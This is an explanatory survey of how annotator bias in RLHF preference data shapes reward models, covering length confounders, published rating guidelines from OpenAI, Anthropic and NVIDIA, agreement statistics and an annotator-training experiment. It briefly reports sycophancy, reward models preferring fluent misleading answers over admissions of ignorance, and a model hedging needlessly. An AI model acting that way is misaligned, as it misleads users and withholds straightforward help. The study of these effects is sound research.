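# Reducing annotator bias in preference data: pay, training, definitions and diverse annotators, and their limits

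## How annotator bias reaches a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people's recorded judgements favour. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model fluency and a great deal of knowledge, and it also leads the model to reproduce whatever was false or offensive in the text. Developers then want to steer the model towards good answers, but nobody has managed to define a good answer as a formula that a computer could optimise. Most people can compare two answers and say which is better, however, and RLHF converts a large number of these choices into a training signal.

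Annotators, also called raters, labelers or crowdworkers, make the choices, and the record of their choices is preference data. Developers of the most popular models get this data from professional workforces, often through specialist vendors. It is expensive, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a small contract at around $500,000. AI systems now do some of the judging too, though outsiders do not know how much. Preference data is still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

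A model can learn more from these choices than the annotators intended. If annotators tend to choose answers with a feature unrelated to quality, training rewards that feature too.

### From the annotator's screen to the trained model

Suppose a person asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model produces two answers. One gives only the time, six minutes in boiling water. The other gives the same time in its third paragraph, after a history of the egg timer and a note on altitude. The short answer is better for this reader.

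The annotator sees the question with two answers side by side. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which used a fairly standard layout, participants picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Lambert notes that developers often reduce such a rating to a plain choice between the answers before training. The resulting row of data contains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. It doesn't record why the annotator chose as they did, or show that the chosen answer was good, since both may have been wrong and one just less so. When several annotators judge the same pair, developers combine their choices, for instance by majority vote.

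The next step is to build a reward model, a second model (usually a language model with an altered final layer) that takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Its training relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that an annotator prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

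In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model from moving too far from where it was at the start of this step. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it is based on the same formula.

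The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all annotators share a single scale of quality and that each choice measures the gap between two answers on that scale. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, describe such a measurement as "noisy but unbiased", meaning that annotators may make mistakes but do not consistently lean one way. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and different annotators can want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, lists both as violations of the formula's assumptions. The formula still gives each answer a single score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the votes.

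### Noise and bias

Some labelling error is noise, meaning it has no consistent direction. It arises when an annotator is tired, skims, or finds the two answers nearly equal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Across 75 comparisons, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The sample is small, and some reversals may be real changes of mind, but the result suggests how much a single label can vary. Noise shrinks as labels accumulate because the mistakes cancel out.

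Bias is error that leans one way, so averaging doesn't remove it. The egg question shows how it differs from random error. In the first case, each annotator has a one-in-five chance of reading carefully and picking the short answer, and otherwise tosses a coin. Each then wrongly picks the long answer with probability 0.4. In the second case, annotators still toss a coin four times in five, but otherwise pick the long answer because it looks thorough, which raises the probability to 0.6. The chance that a majority vote is wrong is as follows.

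| Annotators voting | Noise only | Lean towards length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Buying more labels solves the problem in the first group but makes the error more certain in the second. A developer who looked only at how often annotators agreed could not tell the groups apart, because any two annotators make the same choice 52% of the time in both.

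A reward model does no better than the vote. With unlimited labels from the second group, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the long answer ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Collecting more labels only brings the estimate closer to this wrong figure. The final stage of training then enlarges the lean towards the long answer. In the mathematics of RLHF, an advantage of c points multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(c/β). At β = 0.1, a 60:40 lean multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or roughly 58. If training reached its theoretical optimum, a model that had given the two answers equally often would give the long one about 98% of the time.

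Ferrara and colleagues produced a similar effect in an actual model. They built a dataset in which every answer was signed with a first name, and they gave sixty simulated annotators an average preference of about one point for women's names. DPO on this data raised the share of answers that the model signed with a woman's name from half to 96%.

### Confounders, and answer length as a known one

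The taste for length in the egg example is a confounder, an influence on the labels that is separate from quality but correlates with features of the answers, so the model learns it as if it were quality. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that scores rose with length. They identified length as a confounding factor and suggested that it may come from annotators' preference for longer text.

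The effect of length on annotators' choices is easy to measure because words can be counted. In MultiPref, a public dataset, 227 annotators judged about 10,500 pairs of answers. Ferrara and colleagues found that annotators preferred the longer answer about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Training with DPO on those labels lengthened a small model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (words or word fragments) and a larger model's from 310 to 378.

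It is harder to tell how much of the preference for longer answers is error, because a longer answer is sometimes more complete. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and quality with practising lawyers. They generated legal work at three levels of quality, and the better version, which was usually also longer, won 67% of comparisons. They then regenerated the weaker documents to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. Assuming that extra length helps a good document as much as brevity hurts it, about 66% of the better documents' advantage over chance was associated with length. Yang and colleagues decline to call that share bias, because careful legal analysis may take more space.

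Reward models can also be more biased than the people whose labels they learn from. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as padding, jargon or vagueness, and compared people's choices with those of reward models. On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) and a clear positive one with the reward models' preferences (+0.36). The training labels had favored these features only slightly. In a sample of them, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had picked it 54.4% of the time.

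Developers can correct for a known confounder. Ferrara and colleagues add a parameter for how strongly annotators favour a stated feature, so that training can attribute part of each choice to that preference. On MultiPref, this removed about half of the extra length. Corrections can also cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalised length during training. The model's answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and, on open-ended questions, less accurate. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), some of the best current reward models overcorrect and penalise long answers.

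An unidentified confounder is one that nobody has named, recorded or tested for, so methods that correct for a named feature leave it in place. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe how one could arise when medical experts and laypeople rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. The experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of technical terms, and like the terminology. If nobody recorded who was an expert, a reward model may attribute the high ratings to the terminology and favour it for laypeople too. Interpreting the labels causally requires that no such hidden influence exists, and the usual way of collecting preference data does little to ensure this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether an annotator's own state is another confounder, shifting during the work and biasing the labels.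 Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate, came to light only after developers had collected the data. A formal proof also shows that some causes cannot be recovered from the labels alone by any method.

### What the labels should record

We can call a tendency in the labels a bias only if we can say what the labels should have recorded. In the egg example, we assumed that the short answer was better, but real questions seldom come with a known better answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Coyne (2026) argues that developers work with different ideas of what annotators are for, generally without defending or even distinguishing those ideas.

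On the extension view, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should choose as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. On the evidence view, annotators supply information about something the designers do not control, such as a fact (whether a drug dose is correct) or a community's attitudes (whether a phrase gives offence). On the authority view, annotators make the decision, and it binds the developer because they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to defer to them.

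Suppose that 60% of annotators want a chatbot to stay out of a contested political question, while its designers want it to answer. The same labels can then be interpreted in three ways. On the extension view, the 60% have made a consistent error, so the labels contain bias. On the authority view, the 60% have settled the matter and the designers are overruled. For someone studying public attitudes, the 60:40 split is the finding, and a majority vote would discard part of it.

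The choice of view also determines which quality checks make sense. Test items with answers set by the designers suit the extension view. Agreement between annotators is a good sign when they are all tracking one standard, but means little when their job is to represent a divided public. Coyne thinks extension and authority are inconsistent within one process, because a developer who presents annotators as representatives of the public and then removes those who disagree with the company no longer has a basis for that claim. Coyne would choose a view for each task, using extension for tone of voice, evidence for medication doses and authority for political controversy. The authority view is the hardest to satisfy because annotation is expensive and developers rely heavily on crowdworkers, who are rarely a representative sample.

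### Four remedies

Developers can improve labels at the source in four practical ways. To reduce noise from haste and guesswork, they can offer better pay, including bonuses for accuracy, which gives annotators a reason to read both answers properly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) puts preference noise above 20% in many datasets. Training is meant to correct annotators who misapply a rule or whose standards drift over time, a problem for which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits. Precise rating definitions are meant to reduce the disagreement that arises when annotators interpret "better" differently. This may easily happen because, according to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many protocols underspecify the criteria. A more diverse pool of annotators is intended to address the bias of a narrow group whose members lean the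 same way.

Adding more diverse annotators can offset a bias only if the new annotators lean differently, and many of them may be needed. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with signatures, a third of the simulated annotators leaned against names that signal a Black person, while the rest leaned towards them. DPO still raised the share of the small model's signatures with those names from 52% to 99%.

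## Written rating instructions at OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA

Precise definitions are the easiest of the four remedies to examine, because some developers have published the instructions they gave their annotators. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2022, in papers on early assistant models. OpenAI defined what a good answer was and coached a small team in applying the definitions, while Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves. NVIDIA has since released open datasets with much longer rating guidelines, along with figures for how much annotators agreed before and after it revised the guidelines and cleaned the labels.

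### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). To be hired, candidates had to pass a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI compared both with its researchers' labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise offensive speech. OpenAI used soft cut-offs of about 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Successful candidates went through onboarding and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

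OpenAI defined an answer as helpful if it followed the user's intention and helped with the task. A truthful answer was accurate and did not mislead. A harmless answer did not harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. Each definition came with examples. A helpful answer should not ramble or assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer should correct the premise instead of calling the matter unclear.

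These aims can conflict, so OpenAI told annotators how to weigh them. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness, but annotators were to favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not high-stakes, as medicine is. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Annotators still had to judge what counted as "much" and "slightly".

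That rule applied only to the final evaluation. When the same team labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first, because teaching a model when to refuse requests raised design questions that OpenAI left for later. The reward model therefore learned a different definition of "better" from the one OpenAI used to judge the finished model. During the project, OpenAI also dropped a label for "potentially harmful" answers, which made annotators speculate about how someone might use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group or contained violent content.

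The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. The comparison was not a controlled test of screening, but it offers no evidence that screening raised agreement. OpenAI used the second group to check whether InstructGPT pleased only the people who had trained it, and found that the second group preferred it to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Ouyang and colleagues also split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the excluded group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. Individual quirks therefore had little influence, but this test could not have detected a habit that all five groups shared.

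OpenAI may have made its model hedge too much by asking annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. When a user asked the trained model what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction led annotators to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. If they are right, the bias came from the written instruction, and annotators who followed it more closely would have made the bias worse.

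### Anthropic's reliance on intuition

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set out to test a training method and chose "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean. Annotators from Upwork and Amazon's crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic told the annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

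Anthropic selected annotators by reading their side of the conversations, on the theory that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge answers well. It did not filter them by agreement. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. As the egg example showed, averaging across a crowd cancels out random errors but not a bias the annotators share. The crowd was also small, since about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data when Anthropic chose whom to keep.

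The researchers later compared their own labels with the annotators' on about 320 items. The labels matched on about 63%, which the researchers describe as poor. They suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. Noise in the annotators' choices could explain this, since a model trained on tens of thousands of choices averages out individual mistakes.

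Anthropic's loose instructions still produced a useful reward model. It picked the better answer in 86% of a set of comparisons that Anthropic had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In its three most confident mistakes, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. For example, when a user asked how American presidential elections work, it scored a fluent explanation with wrong figures far above "I don't know". Bai and colleagues point out that people wrote these test answers, which may have made them unlike anything in the training data. Even so, leaving annotators to their intuitions may have contributed to these mistakes. OpenAI told its annotators to reward humility, which may have made its model hedge too much.

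### Why the agreement figures are not comparable

The ten-point gap between OpenAI's 73% agreement and Anthropic's 63% doesn't show that OpenAI's definitions helped, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's figure compares annotators with one another, while Anthropic's compares annotators with researchers, who may have wanted something different. The tasks also differed. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, while Anthropic's annotators chose between two answers in the middle of a conversation.

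Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are. If two annotators judge independently and each picks the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The same two people with the same instructions would agree 82% of the time on easy pairs, where p is 0.9, but only 52% of the time on close pairs, where p is 0.6, barely above the 50% expected from random choices.

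Cohen's kappa is a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For a choice between two equally popular options, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46 and 63% gives 0.26. NVIDIA uses a version for scores on a scale, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The result also depends on how widely the scores are spread. If nearly every answer deserves top marks, chance alone produces close scores, and a few differences are enough to lower kappa. NVIDIA's kappas therefore cannot be compared with OpenAI's percentage, and even comparing kappas for different attributes in the same dataset can be misleading.

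### NVIDIA's scales and the effect of filtering

For *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA's second dataset of this kind, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators score each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines describe every point on each scale. A 4 for helpfulness means the answer is completely in the spirit of the request, and a 2 means it is partly useful but misses the overall goal.

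A separate verbosity score lets annotators record that an answer is long without marking it up or down for quality. In one worked example, a user supplies a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" earns 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence giving the same answer earns 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. Both get full marks for correctness.

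Three or more of about 1,000 American annotators scored each answer, and two extra annotators joined when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Early agreement was low. NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, then clarified the guidelines on edge cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation and how to score helpfulness when the request itself is unclear. They also cleaned the labels. They kept only the three closest sets of scores for each item, had at least two people review every annotation, and removed the work of annotators whom the vendor distrusted or who often disagreed with others. Finally, NVIDIA dropped about 10% of the items because annotators still differed by more than two points. Kappa rose for every attribute:

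| Attribute | First labels | After clarification and cleaning | After dropping disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The middle column shows the combined effect of clearer guidelines and the removal of dissenting labels, so these figures don't show how much the guidelines contributed. By the end, NVIDIA and its vendor had excluded about half of all annotations.

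Filtering can produce a rise of this size even if the guidelines have no effect. HelpSteer2's annotators also compared the two answers directly, on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report a kappa of 0.489 for these raw choices. Without any annotator changing a judgement, it rose to 0.843 once they kept the three closest labels per item and discarded items where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 once they also left out items whose average was zero. In an extreme case, if five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three choices would always match, so keeping the three closest labels would yield perfect agreement on every item. NVIDIA's finer scales and smaller groups weaken this effect but do not remove it.

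*Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured how well individual HelpSteer2 annotators agreed on the gap between two answers' overall scores, and found a kappa of 0.389. In 24% of pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Much disagreement therefore remained despite detailed definitions.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA extended the method to over 40,000 comparisons and more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. The guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They also explain how to weigh errors. For example, if a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football final, an answer that names Spain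 but gets the date and city wrong should be rated above one that gets both right but names England. NVIDIA also reworded some anchors. In HelpSteer2, the top score for complexity meant that an expert could have written the answer, and it now means that a reader needs deep expertise to understand it.

NVIDIA tells annotators that length should normally have no direct effect on their choice, but that they should slightly prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. This is a clear example of what Coyne calls the extension view, in which annotators apply the designers' judgement. Because NVIDIA published the rule, people who disagree with it can challenge it.

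The instructions seem to have influenced what annotators looked for. NVIDIA asked those judging code to check whether it contained enough explanatory comments, and 38% of their written justifications mentioned length or detail, compared with 31% for general questions. But annotators from different vendors still used the rating scale differently. Those from Scale AI tended to call one answer "better", while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual questions, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual questions were easier and the answers closer in quality. Kappa was high in both groups, at about 0.9 for Scale AI and 0.86 for Translated, but NVIDIA calculated it within each group, so it doesn't measure differences between them. The overall kappa of 0.89 is again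 for filtered data, and Wang and colleagues credit it to the combination of strict recruitment, quality control and filtering.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Careful annotators can still disagree if they define "helpful" differently. Suppose a user says they have failed their driving test for the third time and asks what to do. One answer explains the most common reasons for failing, another consoles the user, and a third gives a practice plan and the steps for booking a new test. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the explanation. One who takes it to mean supportive picks the consolation, and one who takes it to mean actionable picks the plan.

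All three annotators could make the same choices again if a developer showed them the same answers a week later. A repeat test, like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would then give each of them a perfect score, because it measures how much an annotator wavers. Their difference shows up only when several people judge the same item, and to save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. A reward model trained on such data learns a blend of the readings, weighted by how many labels each kind of annotator supplied.

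In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much latitude a list of principles leaves annotators. They borrowed 21 principles, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech", and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which of two answers better fitted each principle, or whether neither did. This sorted the pairs of answers into three groups. In the first, at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other, so the principles settled the choice. In the second, principles favoured different answers, so the annotator had to decide which principles mattered more. In the third, no principle favoured either answer, so the annotator had no guidance.

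Buyl and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's harmlessness data and to a safety dataset from Peking University. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In these cases, Anthropic's annotators sided most often with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, though they sometimes went against each of them. When the principles all favored the same response, the annotators' labels contradicted them in 28.9% of pairs. In the Peking data, the figure was 14% for safety labels and 20% for helpfulness labels.

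Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which is too strong. Anthropic's annotators had never worked from these principles, and the supposed consensus is only GPT-4o's reading of them. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o's own choices contradicted that consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the 28.9% must therefore reflect differences of interpretation. Buyl and colleagues also found a trade-off that applies to any set of guidelines. More specific principles conflict less often but leave more pairs that no principle covers, and adding principles to cover those pairs creates new conflicts. OpenAI met the same problem when it had to explain how much helpfulness could outweigh a small loss of truth, and it ended by asking annotators to use their best judgement.

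### Agreement on a mistaken definition

High agreement shows that annotators are applying the same standard, but not that the standard is right. Suppose a written definition favors the better answer in 80% of pairs and the worse one in the other 20%, perhaps because it overvalues hedging. Suppose also that each annotator follows the definition 70% of the time when its wording is vague and 95% of the time when it is clear, and otherwise picks the other answer.

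| | Vague wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 58% | 91% |
| A single label is correct, across all pairs | 62% | 77% |
| A majority of five is wrong, where the definition is wrong | 84% | 99.9% |

The clearer wording is worth having because it makes the labels more accurate overall. But accuracy can't exceed 80%, however well annotators apply the definition, and where the definition is wrong, clearer wording leads nearly all annotators to make an error that a few might otherwise have resisted. A developer who measured only agreement would see it rise from 58% to 91% and would not notice the problem.

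Filtering by agreement can then remove the evidence of a shared mistake. Suppose two annotators give a plausible but false answer 4 for helpfulness, while a third looks up the claim and gives it 1. Under HelpSteer2's rules, the gap exceeds two points, so two more annotators rate the answer. If they also miss the error and give it 4, the three closest scores are all 4. The careful annotator's score is dropped, agreement on the item is perfect, and an annotator who is often right in this way may be removed for disagreeing with others. The human reviews that NVIDIA required might catch the mistake, but it would not show up in the agreement figure.

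Outside tests better show what precise definitions achieve. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model, Llama 3 70B, on different datasets and scored them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The model trained on HelpSteer2 chose the better answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 73.9% for one trained on Anthropic's loosely defined labels. But the model trained on the original HelpSteer came last with 66.1%, even though NVIDIA largely reused that dataset's guidelines for HelpSteer2. The original had only one annotator per answer, and all its answers came from a single, weaker model. Better answers to judge, more annotators and heavier filtering probably explain much of HelpSteer2's lead.

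The evidence on length is more favourable to written definitions. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness scores was 0.26 in the original HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. The answers had also changed, so the guidelines may not explain the whole drop, but annotators who scored length separately gave it little weight when they judged helpfulness. Writing a definition down also makes its faults easier to find. OpenAI could trace the hedging to a probable cause because it knew what it had asked annotators to do, whereas a bias in Anthropic's labels could have come from any of the annotators' own definitions. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the labels. The most direct test is to teach a rule to a randomly chosen group of annotators, let them practise it, and compare their labels with those of a group that never saw it.

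Definitions can only address a bias that their writers know about. NVIDIA could write rules about length because researchers had already identified the preference for long answers. Sycophancy was discovered in Anthropic's data only after the annotators had finished, too late for a rule against it. An annotator who sincerely thought agreeable answers were more helpful would have passed every repeat test, and if the other annotators thought so too, agreement between them would have been high.

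## An experiment in training annotators to apply a stated rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught some people a rule for comparing two options and others no rule, then compared the groups' choices. The options were routes in a simple driving game rather than chatbot answers, which makes the experiment less realistic. But unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, the researchers had written the scoring themselves, so they knew which route each rule favoured and could test whether a computer recovered the scoring from people's choices.

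### The driving game and its two rules

The player drives a van across a grid of squares. The player loses one point for each move, or two on brick, and gains one point for a coin. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the game, while hitting a sheep loses 50 and also ends it. Participants learned the scoring by driving the van themselves. They then saw pairs of short routes, mostly three moves long, and chose between them.

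One way to compare routes is by total reward, the sum of the points collected along each (the researchers call it partial return). Another is by regret, which measures how far a route falls short of the best possible decisions:

regret = V(start) − (total reward + V(end))

Here V is the highest score a driver could still collect from a given position. The total-reward rule favours the route that has earned more so far, and the regret rule favours the one that has given up less of the possible score.

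Suppose the van starts four moves from the goal on plain road. Route A goes three squares towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Route B goes three squares away from the goal and picks up a coin on the last, for a total of −2, so the total-reward rule favours B. But Route A leaves the van one move from the goal, where it can still finish with 46 points, the most possible from that start, so the route's regret is 0. Route B leaves the van seven moves away, where it can finish with only 41, so the route's regret is 5 and the regret rule favours A. With these numbers, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people choose B 73% of the time under the total-reward rule and A 99% of the time under the regret rule.

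The designer of an RLHF algorithm has to assume one rule or the other, because the data contain only the choices. If people pick B because it has earned more so far, an algorithm based on total reward can correctly infer that coins are worth something, but one based on regret would wrongly infer that driving away from the goal was a good decision. Most algorithms assume total reward, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that untrained people's choices fit regret better. In their example, one car is speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has lost fewer points so far, but most people would probably prefer the second car's driving.

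Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose, so that their choices would suit whichever algorithm a developer had picked, instead of adapting the algorithm to people.

### Three ways to change people's choices

The researchers first showed 39 participants each route's total reward and 43 participants its regret, while a control group of 42 saw only the routes. Nobody told the participants to use the figures, but many did, and the share of choices that matched the displayed quantity rose to about 75% for both rules. A developer could not normally display these figures, because calculating them requires knowing the true scoring in advance. The researchers treated this step as a check on whether people's choices could be shifted at all.

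Training is a more practical method. Ten participants learned to calculate total reward, ten learned to calculate the components of regret, and ten formed a control group. The trained participants first judged six practice pairs without guidance. The researchers then told them the rule, took them through a worked example and gave them six more pairs with feedback on each choice. Next, the researchers warned them how not to choose (those learning regret, for example, were not to pick a route merely because its score so far was higher) and gave them another six pairs with feedback. Finally, each participant judged 50 pairs from a new map without help.

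The simplest method was to change only the question. A control group of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group of nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards total reward. A third group of nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret.

For each method, the researchers also fitted a reward function, the game's equivalent of a reward model, to batches of the choices. They then computed the best driving under that function and scored it with the real reward function. Driving counted as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. The last column of the table shows whether a method's choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's did. The experiments did not all use the same routes, so the percentages are best compared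 within a row.

| Method | Rule | Participants (method / control) | Choices matching the rule (control → method) | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | Total reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the quantities | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Poor |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
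| Changing the question | Total reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |

Training clearly moved people towards both rules, though about a quarter of their choices still did not match the rule. Some of the effect may come from the wording of the question, because the trained groups were not asked the neutral one. People trained on total reward, for instance, were asked which path had "the highest score so far". The new questions alone had a significant effect only for total reward.

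A question can also have unintended effects. In one version of the game, tunnels sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could end badly through bad luck. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider where the van ended up, even when that was due to luck. The question did not significantly increase that tendency, but it shifted choices towards the regret rule, which depends on the quality of the decisions, not on luck.

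The poor result for training in total reward shows that people can follow a rule well and still produce data from which a model learns badly. Suppose every route in a dataset is three moves long, and we add ten points to the reward for every move. Both totals in each pair rise by 30, so the choices stay the same, and an algorithm that uses only differences in total reward cannot tell the two scorings apart. But under the altered scoring, a van earns points by driving around endlessly. To rule this out, the data must include pairs in which one route ends early, and the randomly generated routes included too few of the right kind. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, with computer-generated labels based on the rule, the learned driving improved. The fault therefore lay at least partly in the choice of routes, which annotator training could not have fixed.

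These results come from small groups. The tests for the training experiment treated several hundred choices per group as separate observations, although they came from only ten people, each of whom may have had a consistent habit. The researchers also removed participants who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred a route that hit a sheep to one that did not. In the question experiment, they removed 33 of 60 people. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 from the control group, nine of 19 from the total-reward group and one of 11 from the regret group. Such uneven losses can make groups differ despite random assignment. Training might also have worked simply by helping people understand the scoring. The researchers consider this unlikely, because better understanding alone should have made a group match both rules more closely, and each trained group fitted its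 own rule best.

### Trained participants in an unfamiliar game

Developers seldom know the true scoring of the task they need labels for, so they would have to train annotators on one task and hope that the skill carried over to another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether it would with three more groups of ten people. After the same training in the driving game, participants learned a space game with different scoring, in which they lost five points for each move and 15 for crossing an asteroid field. They then judged routes in the space game.

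Training in total reward brought annotators' choices closer to the rule. The trained group's choices matched it 86.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the control group. Training in regret had no visible effect, with 72.6% for the trained group and 72.9% for the control group. The researchers suspect fatigue, since participants had to learn two games and a demanding calculation before judging any pairs. On a seven-point scale, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the total-reward group. The regret group also rated its ability to work out the required quantity lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0.

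These ratings offer only modest support for fatigue, because 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale. The lower self-rated ability fits inexperience at least as well. To apply the regret rule, people must know how a perfect driver would continue, and participants had only just been introduced to the space game. Knox and colleagues had warned that the rule assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely where they lack expertise. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed the regret rule fairly closely. Oddly, the regret group's choices led to a better reward function than the control group's, although they matched the rule no more often.

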